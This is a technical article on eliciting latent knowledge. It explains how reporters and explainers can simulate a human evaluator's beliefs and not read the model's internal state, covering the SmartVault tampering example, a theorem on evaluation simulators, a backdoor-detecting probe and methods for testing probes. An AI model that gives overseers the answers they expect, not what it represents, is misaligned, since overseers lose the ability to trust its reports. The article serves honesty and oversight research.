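# Reporters That Simulate an Answer Instead of Translating the Model: Observed Cases and Tested Penalties

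## Translators and simulators in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it represents about the world, including facts that its developers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, named the problem in December 2021. The usual plan is to train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions about a model from that model's internal state. A direct translator is a reporter that reads off what the model represents, while a simulator is one that works out a plausible answer by itself. The two can give identical answers to every question that people can grade and still disagree on the questions people can't grade, which are the ones they wanted a reporter for.

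### Activations, probes, readout heads and explainers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, for each position in the text, it holds a vector of numbers called an activation. In the transformer, the architecture behind current chat assistants, every layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

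$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP term transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation in a middle layer is therefore the encoded input plus everything the earlier layers have added. It can carry both the input text and what the model has computed from it, and this mixture causes much of the difficulty with reporters.

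A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from an activation. The simplest way to build one is to take the average activation over examples that have the property, subtract the average over examples that lack it, and score new activations by how far they lie along the resulting direction. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 probe of this kind, built from a handful of contrasting prompts (an assistant answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous). It detected when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. They also warn against reading too much into such results, because a successful probe establishes that the information is present in the activation but not that the model uses it.

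A readout head is an output layer attached to a model to answer one fixed question. Developers often train it together with part of the underlying model, so training a readout head, unlike training a probe, can change what it reads.

An explainer model, or verbalizer, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, distinguish two types. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a language model as it runs. If the receiving model is a copy of the model under study, it needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning inserts the activations from all positions at one layer and fine-tunes the receiving model on questions and answers about them. Probes, readout heads and explainers are all reporters, and the subject model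 is the model whose state they are supposed to describe.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with a toy scenario. An AI system protects a diamond by operating the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The system's core is a predictor, a model that predicts future camera footage from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge predicted footage, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage they would judge best.

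Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. In some of them, the camera shows a diamond when there is none in the room, because a thief has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. The search doesn't avoid these sequences, since the footage looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must still represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict what the camera will show afterward. They work from clear cases of "knowledge" rather than a definition. In a clear case, some feature of the model's computation tracks the answer to a concrete question about the world, and the model predicts better because of it. Borderline questions, such as whether a strawberry assembled from scratch is a strawberry, fall outside what they call narrow elicitation, and so do concepts that people lack.

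The reporter is a second output head that shares the computation the predictor uses to model the situation, and then answers questions about that situation. To train it, developers collect scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault. People can understand everything that happens in these scenarios, including crude tampering, so they can label the answers confidently. Developers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI does things that nobody can understand.

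To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human labeller each reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The labeller's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator computes the labeller's variable from the predictor's by finding the coordinates that hold the diamond and looking up which of the labeller's categories they fall into. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and runs the labeller's own inference on them, so it outputs what the labeller would believe after watching that footage.

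The arithmetic of training is short. Write $h(x)$ for the labeller's answer in case $x$, and $t(x)$ for the answer that follows from the predictor's state. The labels are the $h(x)$, so if the loss is the share of $N$ training cases that a reporter gets "wrong",

$$L_{\text{simulator}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h(x_i)] = 0, \qquad L_{\text{translator}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[t(x_i) \neq h(x_i)].$$

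The simulator's loss is always zero. The translator's loss is also zero if people labelled every case correctly and the predictor understood every case, so careful labelling can at best make the two losses equal. If people instead mislabel 2 cases in 100, the translator's loss is 0.02, but the simulator's is still zero because it copies the mistakes.

The table works through one question, "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", with four training cases and one case from deployment.

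| Case | Camera shows | Predictor's state | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody enters | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a robber falls through a trapdoor | Robber vanishes, diamond stays | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a robber leaves with the diamond | Empty pedestal | Diamond gone | No | No | No |
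| Training: a robber tapes a crooked photo over the lens and takes the diamond | Crooked photo of a diamond | Diamond gone | No | No | No |
| Deployment: an action sequence nobody can follow loops old footage while the diamond leaves | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond gone | None; a person would say yes | No | Yes |

The fourth row is included to show that the problem can arise even when the training data contains tampering. Both reporters handle tampering that a person can see. They differ in the last row, where the footage is identical to the first row's and a human viewer cannot interpret the actions, so a procedure that reproduces the viewer's inference has to return the first row's answer. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a 2022 write-up of a contest for solutions, uses the same kind of pair, with identical predicted footage of two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and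 one where it has been stolen behind a hacked camera. If the vault's operators relied on the human simulator to veto bad plans, it would approve the looped-footage plan, and the search would again favour plans that fool people.

Better labels rule out some simulators, but Christiano and colleagues find stronger ones that still match the labels. Suppose the person running the vault deliberately tampers with the camera and then labels the case from inside knowledge. The operator exploits one of a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong. But a reporter that does the best possible inference within the human picture of the world would check all hundred, so it matches the label just as the translator does. It fails only later, on an attack that depends on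 physics no person understands. Christiano and colleagues repeat the exercise with labellers whom AI assistants have helped to learn new science, and again find a stronger simulator that matches the labels. For convenience, they call all of these reporters "human simulators". They conclude that using information beyond the reporter's behaviour "seems necessary", and then try penalties on such things as complexity and computation time, but find a counterexample to each.

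All of this is worst-case reasoning. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a counterexample is a consistent story in which training could produce the bad reporter. The paper says that it is not obvious whether gradient descent would find the translator or the simulator, and that translating plausibly seems, at first sight, the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the predictor has already done the inference. The vault scenario does not show how often real reporters turn out to be simulators, which is an empirical question.

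### Simulators that imitate nobody

A 2022 forum post, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, argues that the danger lies in the reporter's structure, and that the name "human simulator" misleads people into thinking it lies in the reporter having the wrong objective, looking good to humans. With flawless labels, "work out the answer" is no more complicated an objective than "predict what people will say", because predicting people takes human-like reasoning and a further step. So a reporter may contain no model of the labeller. It may have learned to reason from the footage well enough to answer human-level questions, with nothing in its training to make it able to answer harder ones. When the predictor is large and uses unfamiliar concepts, such independent reasoning may also be easier to learn than translation. The human simulator is then one of a wider class of reporters that reason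 independently instead of drawing on the predictor.

The post mentions in passing that a good predictor of surroundings that include people may well represent what those people would think about the situation, and that this representation may be easier to translate than the truth. A reporter that reads this representation is reading the predictor's internal state, but it still outputs the labeller's belief. A direct translator therefore has to read the subject model's own answer to the question, and access to the model's internals is not enough to make a reporter one.

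Explainer models fit fairly easily into the wider class. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions someone called Alice and a question about which country she comes from. The explainer might report what the subject model's activations represent about Alice's origins. Or it might recover only the text of the prompt from those activations and answer from its own knowledge about Alice, which their controlled experiments suggest often happens. An explainer of the second kind conveys no privileged information, which they define as information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model.

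The analogy is imperfect, and the differences affect how one would catch a simulator. An explainer that answers from its own knowledge need not imitate a person, and it may well be better informed than whoever wrote its training labels. In the vault, people want the truth about the diamond so far as the predictor represents it, but with an explainer they usually want the state of the subject model, right or wrong. If the subject model has Alice's country wrong, an explainer that names the correct country is right about Alice but wrong about the model. One can detect a human simulator in cases where the labeller is fooled, but detecting this kind of explainer requires cases where its stored knowledge differs from the subject model's. Researchers commonly use copies of one model in both roles, so such cases are hard to find.

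*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction between translators and simulators to a language model's ordinary output, without a separate reporter. That output may reflect what the model internally represents or what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the core of the informal vault argument into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added decision variables for an agent's choices and utility variables for the reward it receives in training. Arrows into a decision show what the agent sees when it decides. One of their examples is a system that judges whether code is correct. The true status of the code is a variable $Y$, the system's answer is $D$, a human engineer's verdict is $E$, and the reward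 $U$ is 1 when $D$ matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. For subtle bugs, $Y$ is latent for the engineer, who cannot observe it and has to infer it. No arrow can therefore run from $Y$ to the reward, because developers cannot base feedback on something they do not see.

A change in conditions, such as a shift from ordinary code to adversarial code, counts as a new distribution over the variables. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every distribution. The agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. They give the example of a weather-reporting system whose wind gauge jams at "no wind". If the reward depends on the actual wind, as measured at another station, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the remaining instruments or from its prior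 expectations. Robust capability describes only the agent's performance, not how it arrives at its answers.

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time, and who trusts and repeats one of their mistaken calls, is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and sees enough to settle the question. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honest ones, as long as the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

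Evaluators sometimes cannot judge an answer correctly, and two results follow. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. This result generalizes the 2-in-100 case from the vault example. The second result, the impossibility theorem, concerns perfect training feedback. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions $S$ but makes some on a distribution outside $S$. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on $S$, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. Training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of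 an honest agent.

The proof compares two reward functions:

$$U(D) = 1 \text{ if } D \text{ is the most probable value of } Y \text{ given what the agent sees}, \qquad \tilde U(D) = 1 \text{ if } D = E,$$

and both are 0 otherwise. On $S$ the evaluator is always right, so the two functions have the same optimal policies. Now take an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ under every distribution. On $S$ it is optimal for $U$ as well, which makes it robustly capable there, and a strategy that may return any robustly capable agent may return this one. Outside $S$, where the evaluator errs, it gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

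The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will go right, but it gives no probability that training will go wrong. The result depends mostly on the assumption that training is indifferent among all the agents that fit the data. Real training does not choose among them at random, because gradient descent has biases. A proof that these biases favour translators would remove the indifference without any change in the feedback. Christiano and colleagues looked for an argument of that sort and found none that holds in the worst case. The theorem mainly adds to the 2021 discussion by identifying more precisely which premise causes the problem. It also shows that the ambiguity can arise without a mismatch between human and machine concepts, since Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and agent share the same set of variables.

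One response is to stop training on an evaluator's verdicts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system trained to estimate the probability of statements given a fixed body of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that users can ask about X itself instead of getting a forecast of what people would say. The design is still a set of requirements, with no finished procedure for converting raw text into that form. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems of this type, but their simulator theorems assume a reward that follows an evaluator's best guess, which this design tries to remove. Bengio and colleagues concede that they only partly mitigate ELK, because the network could hold beliefs that are never expressed as statements.

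The other way out runs through the subject model's internals. The abstract of the theorem paper restricts the result to strategies that depend "only on agent behaviour", and it is easy to misjudge which methods that restriction covers. Giving a reporter activations as input does not by itself escape it. If the loss scores nothing except the reporter's answers, two reporters with the same answers on the training set receive the same feedback, whatever each of them does with the activations. An ordinary probe or a fine-tuned explainer is in this position. (Strictly, the theorem treats the whole question-answering system as one agent with one set of beliefs. For a separate explainer the argument carries over by analogy and is not something Friedl and colleagues prove.)

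The restriction does not cover feedback that depends on how the reporter reaches its answer. In the vault, the translator's answer depends on the predictor's variables for the diamond's position, while the human simulator's answer depends on the predicted footage. Someone who could alter the position variables while holding the footage fixed would see the translator's answer change but not the simulator's, without needing to know where the diamond really is. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods as a direction for future work. The theorem does not guarantee that any such method succeeds, and the counterexamples of 2021 already include simulators that satisfy a penalty on their internal computation. Unlike in the toy scenario, the position variables in a trained network are not labeled, so an experimenter has to find them first, often with a probe.

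## How to test whether an answer comes from the model's computation

A trained network's variables are unlabeled, so the practical way to test a reporter is by elimination. The tester lists every source that could have produced an answer, then withholds or alters one at a time and checks whether the answer changes.

### Where an answer can come from

Suppose a subject model has read an interview with a woman called Ines Prado. A reporter receives activations from that run, together with the question "Does the model take Ines Prado to be Portuguese?", and answers yes. That answer has five possible sources:

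1. The wording of the question. People who write such questions tend to name the right country, so "yes" is a fair guess before any activation arrives.
2. The reporter's stored knowledge. An explainer may have learned about this person or about which names are common in Portugal.
3. The input text, recovered from the activations. The interview mentions a childhood in Porto, and the reporter reconstructs that phrase and draws the obvious conclusion. This is text inversion.
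4. The label-giver's beliefs. The reporter has learned to give the answer that whoever labelled its training data would have given.
5. The subject model's own computation. The subject has settled on a nationality, rightly or wrongly, and the reporter reads it off.

Any of the five can produce a correct answer, so a high score is weak evidence of where the answer came from. They can also combine, as when text inversion supplies the facts and stored knowledge supplies the inference. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* identifies both as confounds in tests of activation oracles, which are explainers fine-tuned to answer free-form questions about activations.

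### The tests in order

The first tests are the easiest because they need only extra runs of the reporter and a rival system. The later ones need specially trained subjects or carefully chosen cases.

The first step is to compare the reporter with a text-only baseline, a system that sees the question and the subject's input text but no activations. Li and colleagues built theirs by giving the text and the question directly to the model that otherwise served as the explainer. If the reporter clearly beats a baseline that had a fair chance, it must be using more than the question, the text and general knowledge. The baseline should see all the text up to the position of the activations, because attention carries information forward from earlier words. It should also have equivalent training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes one way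 to do this, which is to train another copy of the model on the same objective with the text in place of the activations. Scoring rules can also make the comparison unfair. Li and colleagues accepted an answer only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which can penalize a baseline that gives wordy answers.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, set the correct answers by experiment, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion about the subject. Each question asks whether an edit to a prompt would change how often the subject shows some behaviour. They ran the edited prompt repeatedly and counted the answer as yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if it moved by at most 15. An AI agent then predicted the outcome, either from the transcript alone or with the help of an interpretability tool. None of the three tools they tried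 improved its predictions.

Another way to test the trained reporter itself is to leave its activation slots empty and ask the same questions. Answers that stay the same come from the question's wording or from stored knowledge, including what the reporter learned in training about the usual answers. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that the answers came from the activations, because an empty slot is an unfamiliar input and may cause errors for that reason alone. A milder version of the test fills the slots with the average activation over many inputs.

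The tester can keep the question and replace the activations with those from another input that has a different correct answer. The replacements are real activations, so the test avoids giving the reporter artificial ones. Bauer and colleagues used this "swap test" as one criterion for rewarding an explainer during training. If the answer changes to match the new input, it cannot come from the question and stored knowledge alone, but the reporter may still have recovered the input's text from the activations and answered from that. If the reporter samples its answers, the tester should also rerun it on unchanged activations to see how often its answers change by chance.

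To isolate stored knowledge, the tester gives the reporter and the subject different knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned subjects on biographies of invented people that the reporter's training had not included, so a correct answer about one of them had to come from the subject. They also taught the biographies to the reporter alone. A reporter that only translated the subject's activations would then have had nothing to report, so the correct answers they obtained pointed to stored knowledge. *Activation Oracles* (2025) likewise evaluates reporters on secret words and biographical facts that fine-tuning put into the subject and that the input text does not contain. Success on such facts rules out both text inversion and stored knowledge, provided the tester confirms that the subject learned the facts and the answers are hard to guess. If the answer is one of a few popular sports, for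 example, a method that gets one attempt per layer will often hit the right one by luck. Li and colleagues also suggest collecting inputs on which the two models already answer differently and checking whether the reporter changes its answer when it receives the subject's activations.

Tests that use planted facts are limited to facts a tester can plant. A more general way to rule out text inversion is to compare cases with identical text but different internal states. Bauer and colleagues' benchmark contains a mild version, in which the reporter receives activations from the same tokens preceded by different text. The reporter might still recover some of that earlier text. In a stricter version, the tester fine-tunes two copies of the subject to hold different facts, then runs the same whole text through both.

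Another way to get such a pair is to overwrite part of the subject's state during a run. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using models trained to report their own low-level values, such as how strongly a single neuron fires. They scored the reports on both naturally occurring and overwritten values. If a model reports natural values well but overwritten ones poorly, this indicates what they call causal bypass, in which the reports depend on something correlated with the value instead of the value itself. The opposite pattern suggests that the model detects tampering without reading the ordinary value. Tang and colleagues therefore require high scores on both.

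The test of the label-giver's beliefs comes last because a reporter that reads those beliefs from the subject's own representation of people can pass the other tests. To detect such a reporter, the tester collects questions on which the label-giver is wrong and the subject is right, and counts how often the reporter agrees with each. The tester needs independent evidence that the subject is right, such as behaviour that would make no sense otherwise, because if the subject shares the mistake, a translator and a simulator give the same wrong answer. The test also covers only questions whose answers the tester knows, so it cannot rule out the stronger simulators of the vault scenario, which fail only where nobody can tell.

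### Gain and follow rate

Two numbers capture most of what the cheap tests measure. The gain $G$ is the reporter's accuracy minus that of the best text-only baseline. The follow rate $F$ is the share of swaps after which the answer changes to the one that fits the donor, meaning the input that supplied the new activations:

$$G = A_{\text{reporter}} - \max_b A_b, \qquad F = \frac{\text{swaps after which the answer changes to fit the donor}}{\text{all swaps}}.$$

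The count includes only swaps between inputs with different correct answers. A reporter that always outputs "yes" has a follow rate of zero because its answer never changes.

The invented figures in the table show why a tester needs more than either number.

| Reporter and questions | Best baseline | Reporter | Gain | Follow rate | Identical-text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from the question's wording | 90% | 60% | −30 points | 0% | 50% |
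| Recovers the text, easy questions | 90% | 90% | 0 | 85% | 50% |
| Direct translator, easy questions | 90% | 90% | 0 | 85% | 95% |
| Recovers the text, baseline sees only the last sentence | 70% | 90% | +20 points | 85% | 50% |
| Direct translator, questions the text does not settle | 55% | 90% | +35 points | 85% | 95% |

A reporter that recovers text from the activations passes the swap test because the swapped-in activations encode a different text. On easy questions, the translator scores the same as the baseline because the subject reaches the same conclusion as any reader of the text. The two reporters therefore have the same gain and follow rate on those questions. If the baseline is weak, the text-recovering reporter can have a positive gain, though a smaller one than the translator has on hard questions.

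Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines which questions leave room for a gain. Let $\pi$ be one run of the subject, including its weights, input and computation, and let $A(\pi)$ be the set of claims that are true of that run. An observer who sees only $X(\pi)$, such as the transcript or an activation, can settle the claims

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap\,\{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\},$$

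that is, the claims true of every run that would have looked the same to that observer. Someone who reads the transcript and the activations can therefore outperform someone who reads only the transcript on claims that the transcript leaves open, and nowhere else. A reporter that sees only activations may do worse than a transcript reader on the rest, since an activation need not encode every detail of its input.

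A small change can turn a question about the text into one about the model's computation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed a subject 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one more with the mark beside a wrong option. Whether the mark points to the right answer is a fact about the text. They asked instead whether the mark had caused the subject's error, and checked the answer by removing the mark and running the subject again.

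Even on hard questions, a baseline that is a copy of the subject may match a reporter that translates the subject's activations. Bauer and colleagues point out that such a copy can recompute the same activations from the text. When the subject is a fine-tuned model, the baseline should therefore be a copy without that fine-tuning.

### A worked example with identical text

Suppose a tester invents 40 people and fine-tunes two copies of a subject on their biographies. For 20 of the people, copy A learns that the person is Portuguese and copy B learns that the person is Peruvian. For the other 20, the nationalities are swapped, so recognizing which copy produced an activation does not reveal the answer. The tester runs the same sentence about each person through both copies and asks the reporter whether the model takes that person to be Portuguese. Because the people are invented, the reporter's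 answer is correct if it matches what the copy takes the nationality to be.

This gives 40 pairs and 80 answers. A reporter that depends only on the text gives the same answer to both members of a pair, so it is right about one and wrong about the other and scores exactly 50%. Perfect text inversion doesn't help, because both activations come from the same text. (If such a reporter samples its answers, 50% is its expected score and a particular run can land on either side.)

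Now let $a$ be the number of pairs on which the reporter gets both answers right, $b$ the number on which it gets both wrong, and $n$ the number of pairs. On every other pair it repeats its answer and gets one right. Its score is

$$S = \frac{2a + (n-a-b)}{2n} = \frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2n}.$$

With 16 pairs fully right, 4 fully wrong and 20 repeated answers, the score is $0.5 + 12/80 = 65\%$.

The usual standard error for a proportion, $\sqrt{S(1-S)/N}$ with $N = 80$ answers, is 5.3 percentage points. This formula assumes independent answers, but the two answers in a pair are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for groups of related questions, and found them up to three times as large as the ordinary ones on real benchmarks. The tester can score each pair as 1, ½ or 0 and compute the standard error over the 40 pair scores, which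 gives 5.1 points. The two figures are close here, but for a text-only reporter with fixed answers, every pair scores ½, so the real sampling error is zero while the formula for independent answers gives 5.6 points.

Only the 20 pairs with two different answers provide evidence against a text-only reporter. If such a reporter varied its answers at random, it would get these pairs the right way round as often as the wrong way round, and would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 only 1.2% of the time. A test with 10 pairs in the same proportions also gives 65%, but its standard error is 10.7 points and its split is 4 to 1. Random answers would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time.

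Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the common interval of 1.96 standard errors either side is too narrow for small test sets. It even shrinks to nothing when every answer is right. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval. For a proportion $p$ out of $m$ cases, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m} + \frac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{m}}.$$

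For 16 pairs out of 20, the confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%, which excludes 50%. For 4 out of 5, it runs from 38% to 96%. Both intervals account only for variation among the invented people. Testing more invented people would not show whether the reporter would do as well on other subject models.

### Absent information and simulated answers

A reporter may score 50% on identical-text pairs because it simulates its answers instead of reading them from the activation, or because the activation at the layer and position the tester chose does not contain the fact. The pair score alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

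Whether an explanation reveals a fact depends a good deal on where in the subject the activations come from. When Bazzani and Mossing studied subjects trained to hide a secret word, explanations revealed the word far more often at the start of the subject's reply than elsewhere, and some words were revealed more often from early layers. Using more positions can also help. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why its subject was about to change course, and it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one position and 2.10 with fifty. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some facts may not be in the activations at all, such as what the subject would have done with a different prompt. They distinguish these cases from information that is present but that training gives the explainer no reason to mention, and from information that the explainer has not yet learned to report.

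The extra check is to fit a probe to activations from the same layer and positions that the reporter receives. In the worked example, the tester would make a few hundred more pairs for this and score the probe on people not used in the fitting. If the probe also scores about 50%, the fact is probably absent from those activations, or at least not in a form a linear probe can use, and the tester should try other layers and positions before judging the reporter. If the probe scores 90%, the activations contain the fact and the reporter failed to read it.

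Probes need their own controls, such as randomly assigned labels. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained near-perfect probes for secret words, but caution that the training and test data included examples from the same fine-tuned models. The probes may therefore have detected the model rather than the word. Swapping the nationalities between copies A and B guards against this.

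A causal intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe when it changes the model's answer. The tester runs copy A, replaces its activation at the chosen layer and position with copy B's, and lets the run finish. If copy A now gives copy B's nationality for the person, the activation carries the fact and the model uses it. If the answer stays the same, the fact may have reached the output through another position, so a negative result is less informative.

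If a reporter always answers "no", its accuracy can also hide a successful reading. It scores 50% on the pairs even when the activations move its probabilities in the right direction. Bauer and colleagues tested an oracle that had 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no task, but had a 0.83 probability of scoring a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. This second measure does not depend on the cut-off between the two answers. For identical-text pairs, the tester can check whether the reporter gives "yes" a higher probability on the member for which "yes" is correct.

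Once the tester has ruled out such a habit, a failed reading counts as simulation only if the answers match another source. The tester compares them with the text-only baseline's answers and with the answers the reporter gives without activations. Suppose that, for both copies, the reporter answers yes about everyone with a Portuguese-sounding name and no about everyone else. Then the answers come from stored knowledge, whether or not the activations contain the fact. If the answers match no other source and change from run to run, the reporter is guessing.

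## Probes and readout heads that learn the labels instead of the model's knowledge

Unlike an explainer, a probe starts with no knowledge of the world, so it cannot recall facts about Portugal. It has only its training labels and the activations. If it fails, or succeeds for the wrong reason, there are three likely explanations. First, it may compute the answer from the input text encoded in the activation, which is simulation. Second, its labels may be confounded, meaning that on every training example they agree with some other property, such as the answer the model is about to give, and the probe has learned that property. The human simulator in the vault scenario depends on a label of this kind. Third, the probe may be weak, so that although the activation contains the answer, the probe found a direction that works only on data like its training data.

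### Probes that memorize the task

Before ELK had a name, researchers already worried that probes might learn a task themselves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. For comparison, they built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and using that tag for every occurrence of the word. Nothing in its training would lead a language model to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

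In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was far better at memorizing the random labels. When the task was to find which word each word depends on grammatically, this larger probe did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking its hidden layer raised selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

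Another baseline replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through such a network and fitted a linear probe to the result. It tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. These accuracies alone are too close to show that training taught that layer much about grammar. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the random network relied more on recognizing words. Zhang and Bowman had found a similarly small gap in accuracy in 2018, and the trained network's advantage grew when the probe got fewer training examples. These are clear but simple cases of simulation, since the probe only has to look up a word in a list it has learned.

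Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble language, because it always gives a word the same tag, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that gets its labels by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A high control score can come from the model as well as from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the activations, so that memorizing labels adds to the total.

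Control tasks are still useful when the tester builds them around a particular suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task directly. Early activations help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. For one control, the experimenters shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. (These are differences in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance.)

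A probe's score also depends on how much there was to find. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places it between a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and probed them for a quantity they needed along the way. When the data changed, the ceiling on the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's actual $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the available range that it recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score didn't show that the model had stopped computing the quantity. Garg also computed text-only floors, the scores achievable from the text alone, for four well-known claims about what language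 models represent, concerning geography, the board in the game Othello, truth, and users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others, and for those a high probe score is not evidence of translation.

### Quirky models

When the probe is linear and the test items are new, memorization matters less than what the probe does when the truth differs from the model's output. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 datasets of two-way questions, producing 96 models. Each prompt contains the name Alice or Bob, and the models learned to answer correctly for Alice and to make a systematic error for Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

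They then trained probes on Alice prompts only. There, the correct answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe could learn to report either one. On Bob prompts a probe that follows the output will be wrong wherever Bob is wrong. To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's each one recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

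The floor is a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob prompts, and the ceiling is a probe trained to give correct answers on Alice prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, to imitate a situation where people can label only easy cases. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

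| Probe | Gap recovered, easy Alice questions to hard Bob questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference of means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| Two consistency-based methods trained without labels | 54% each |

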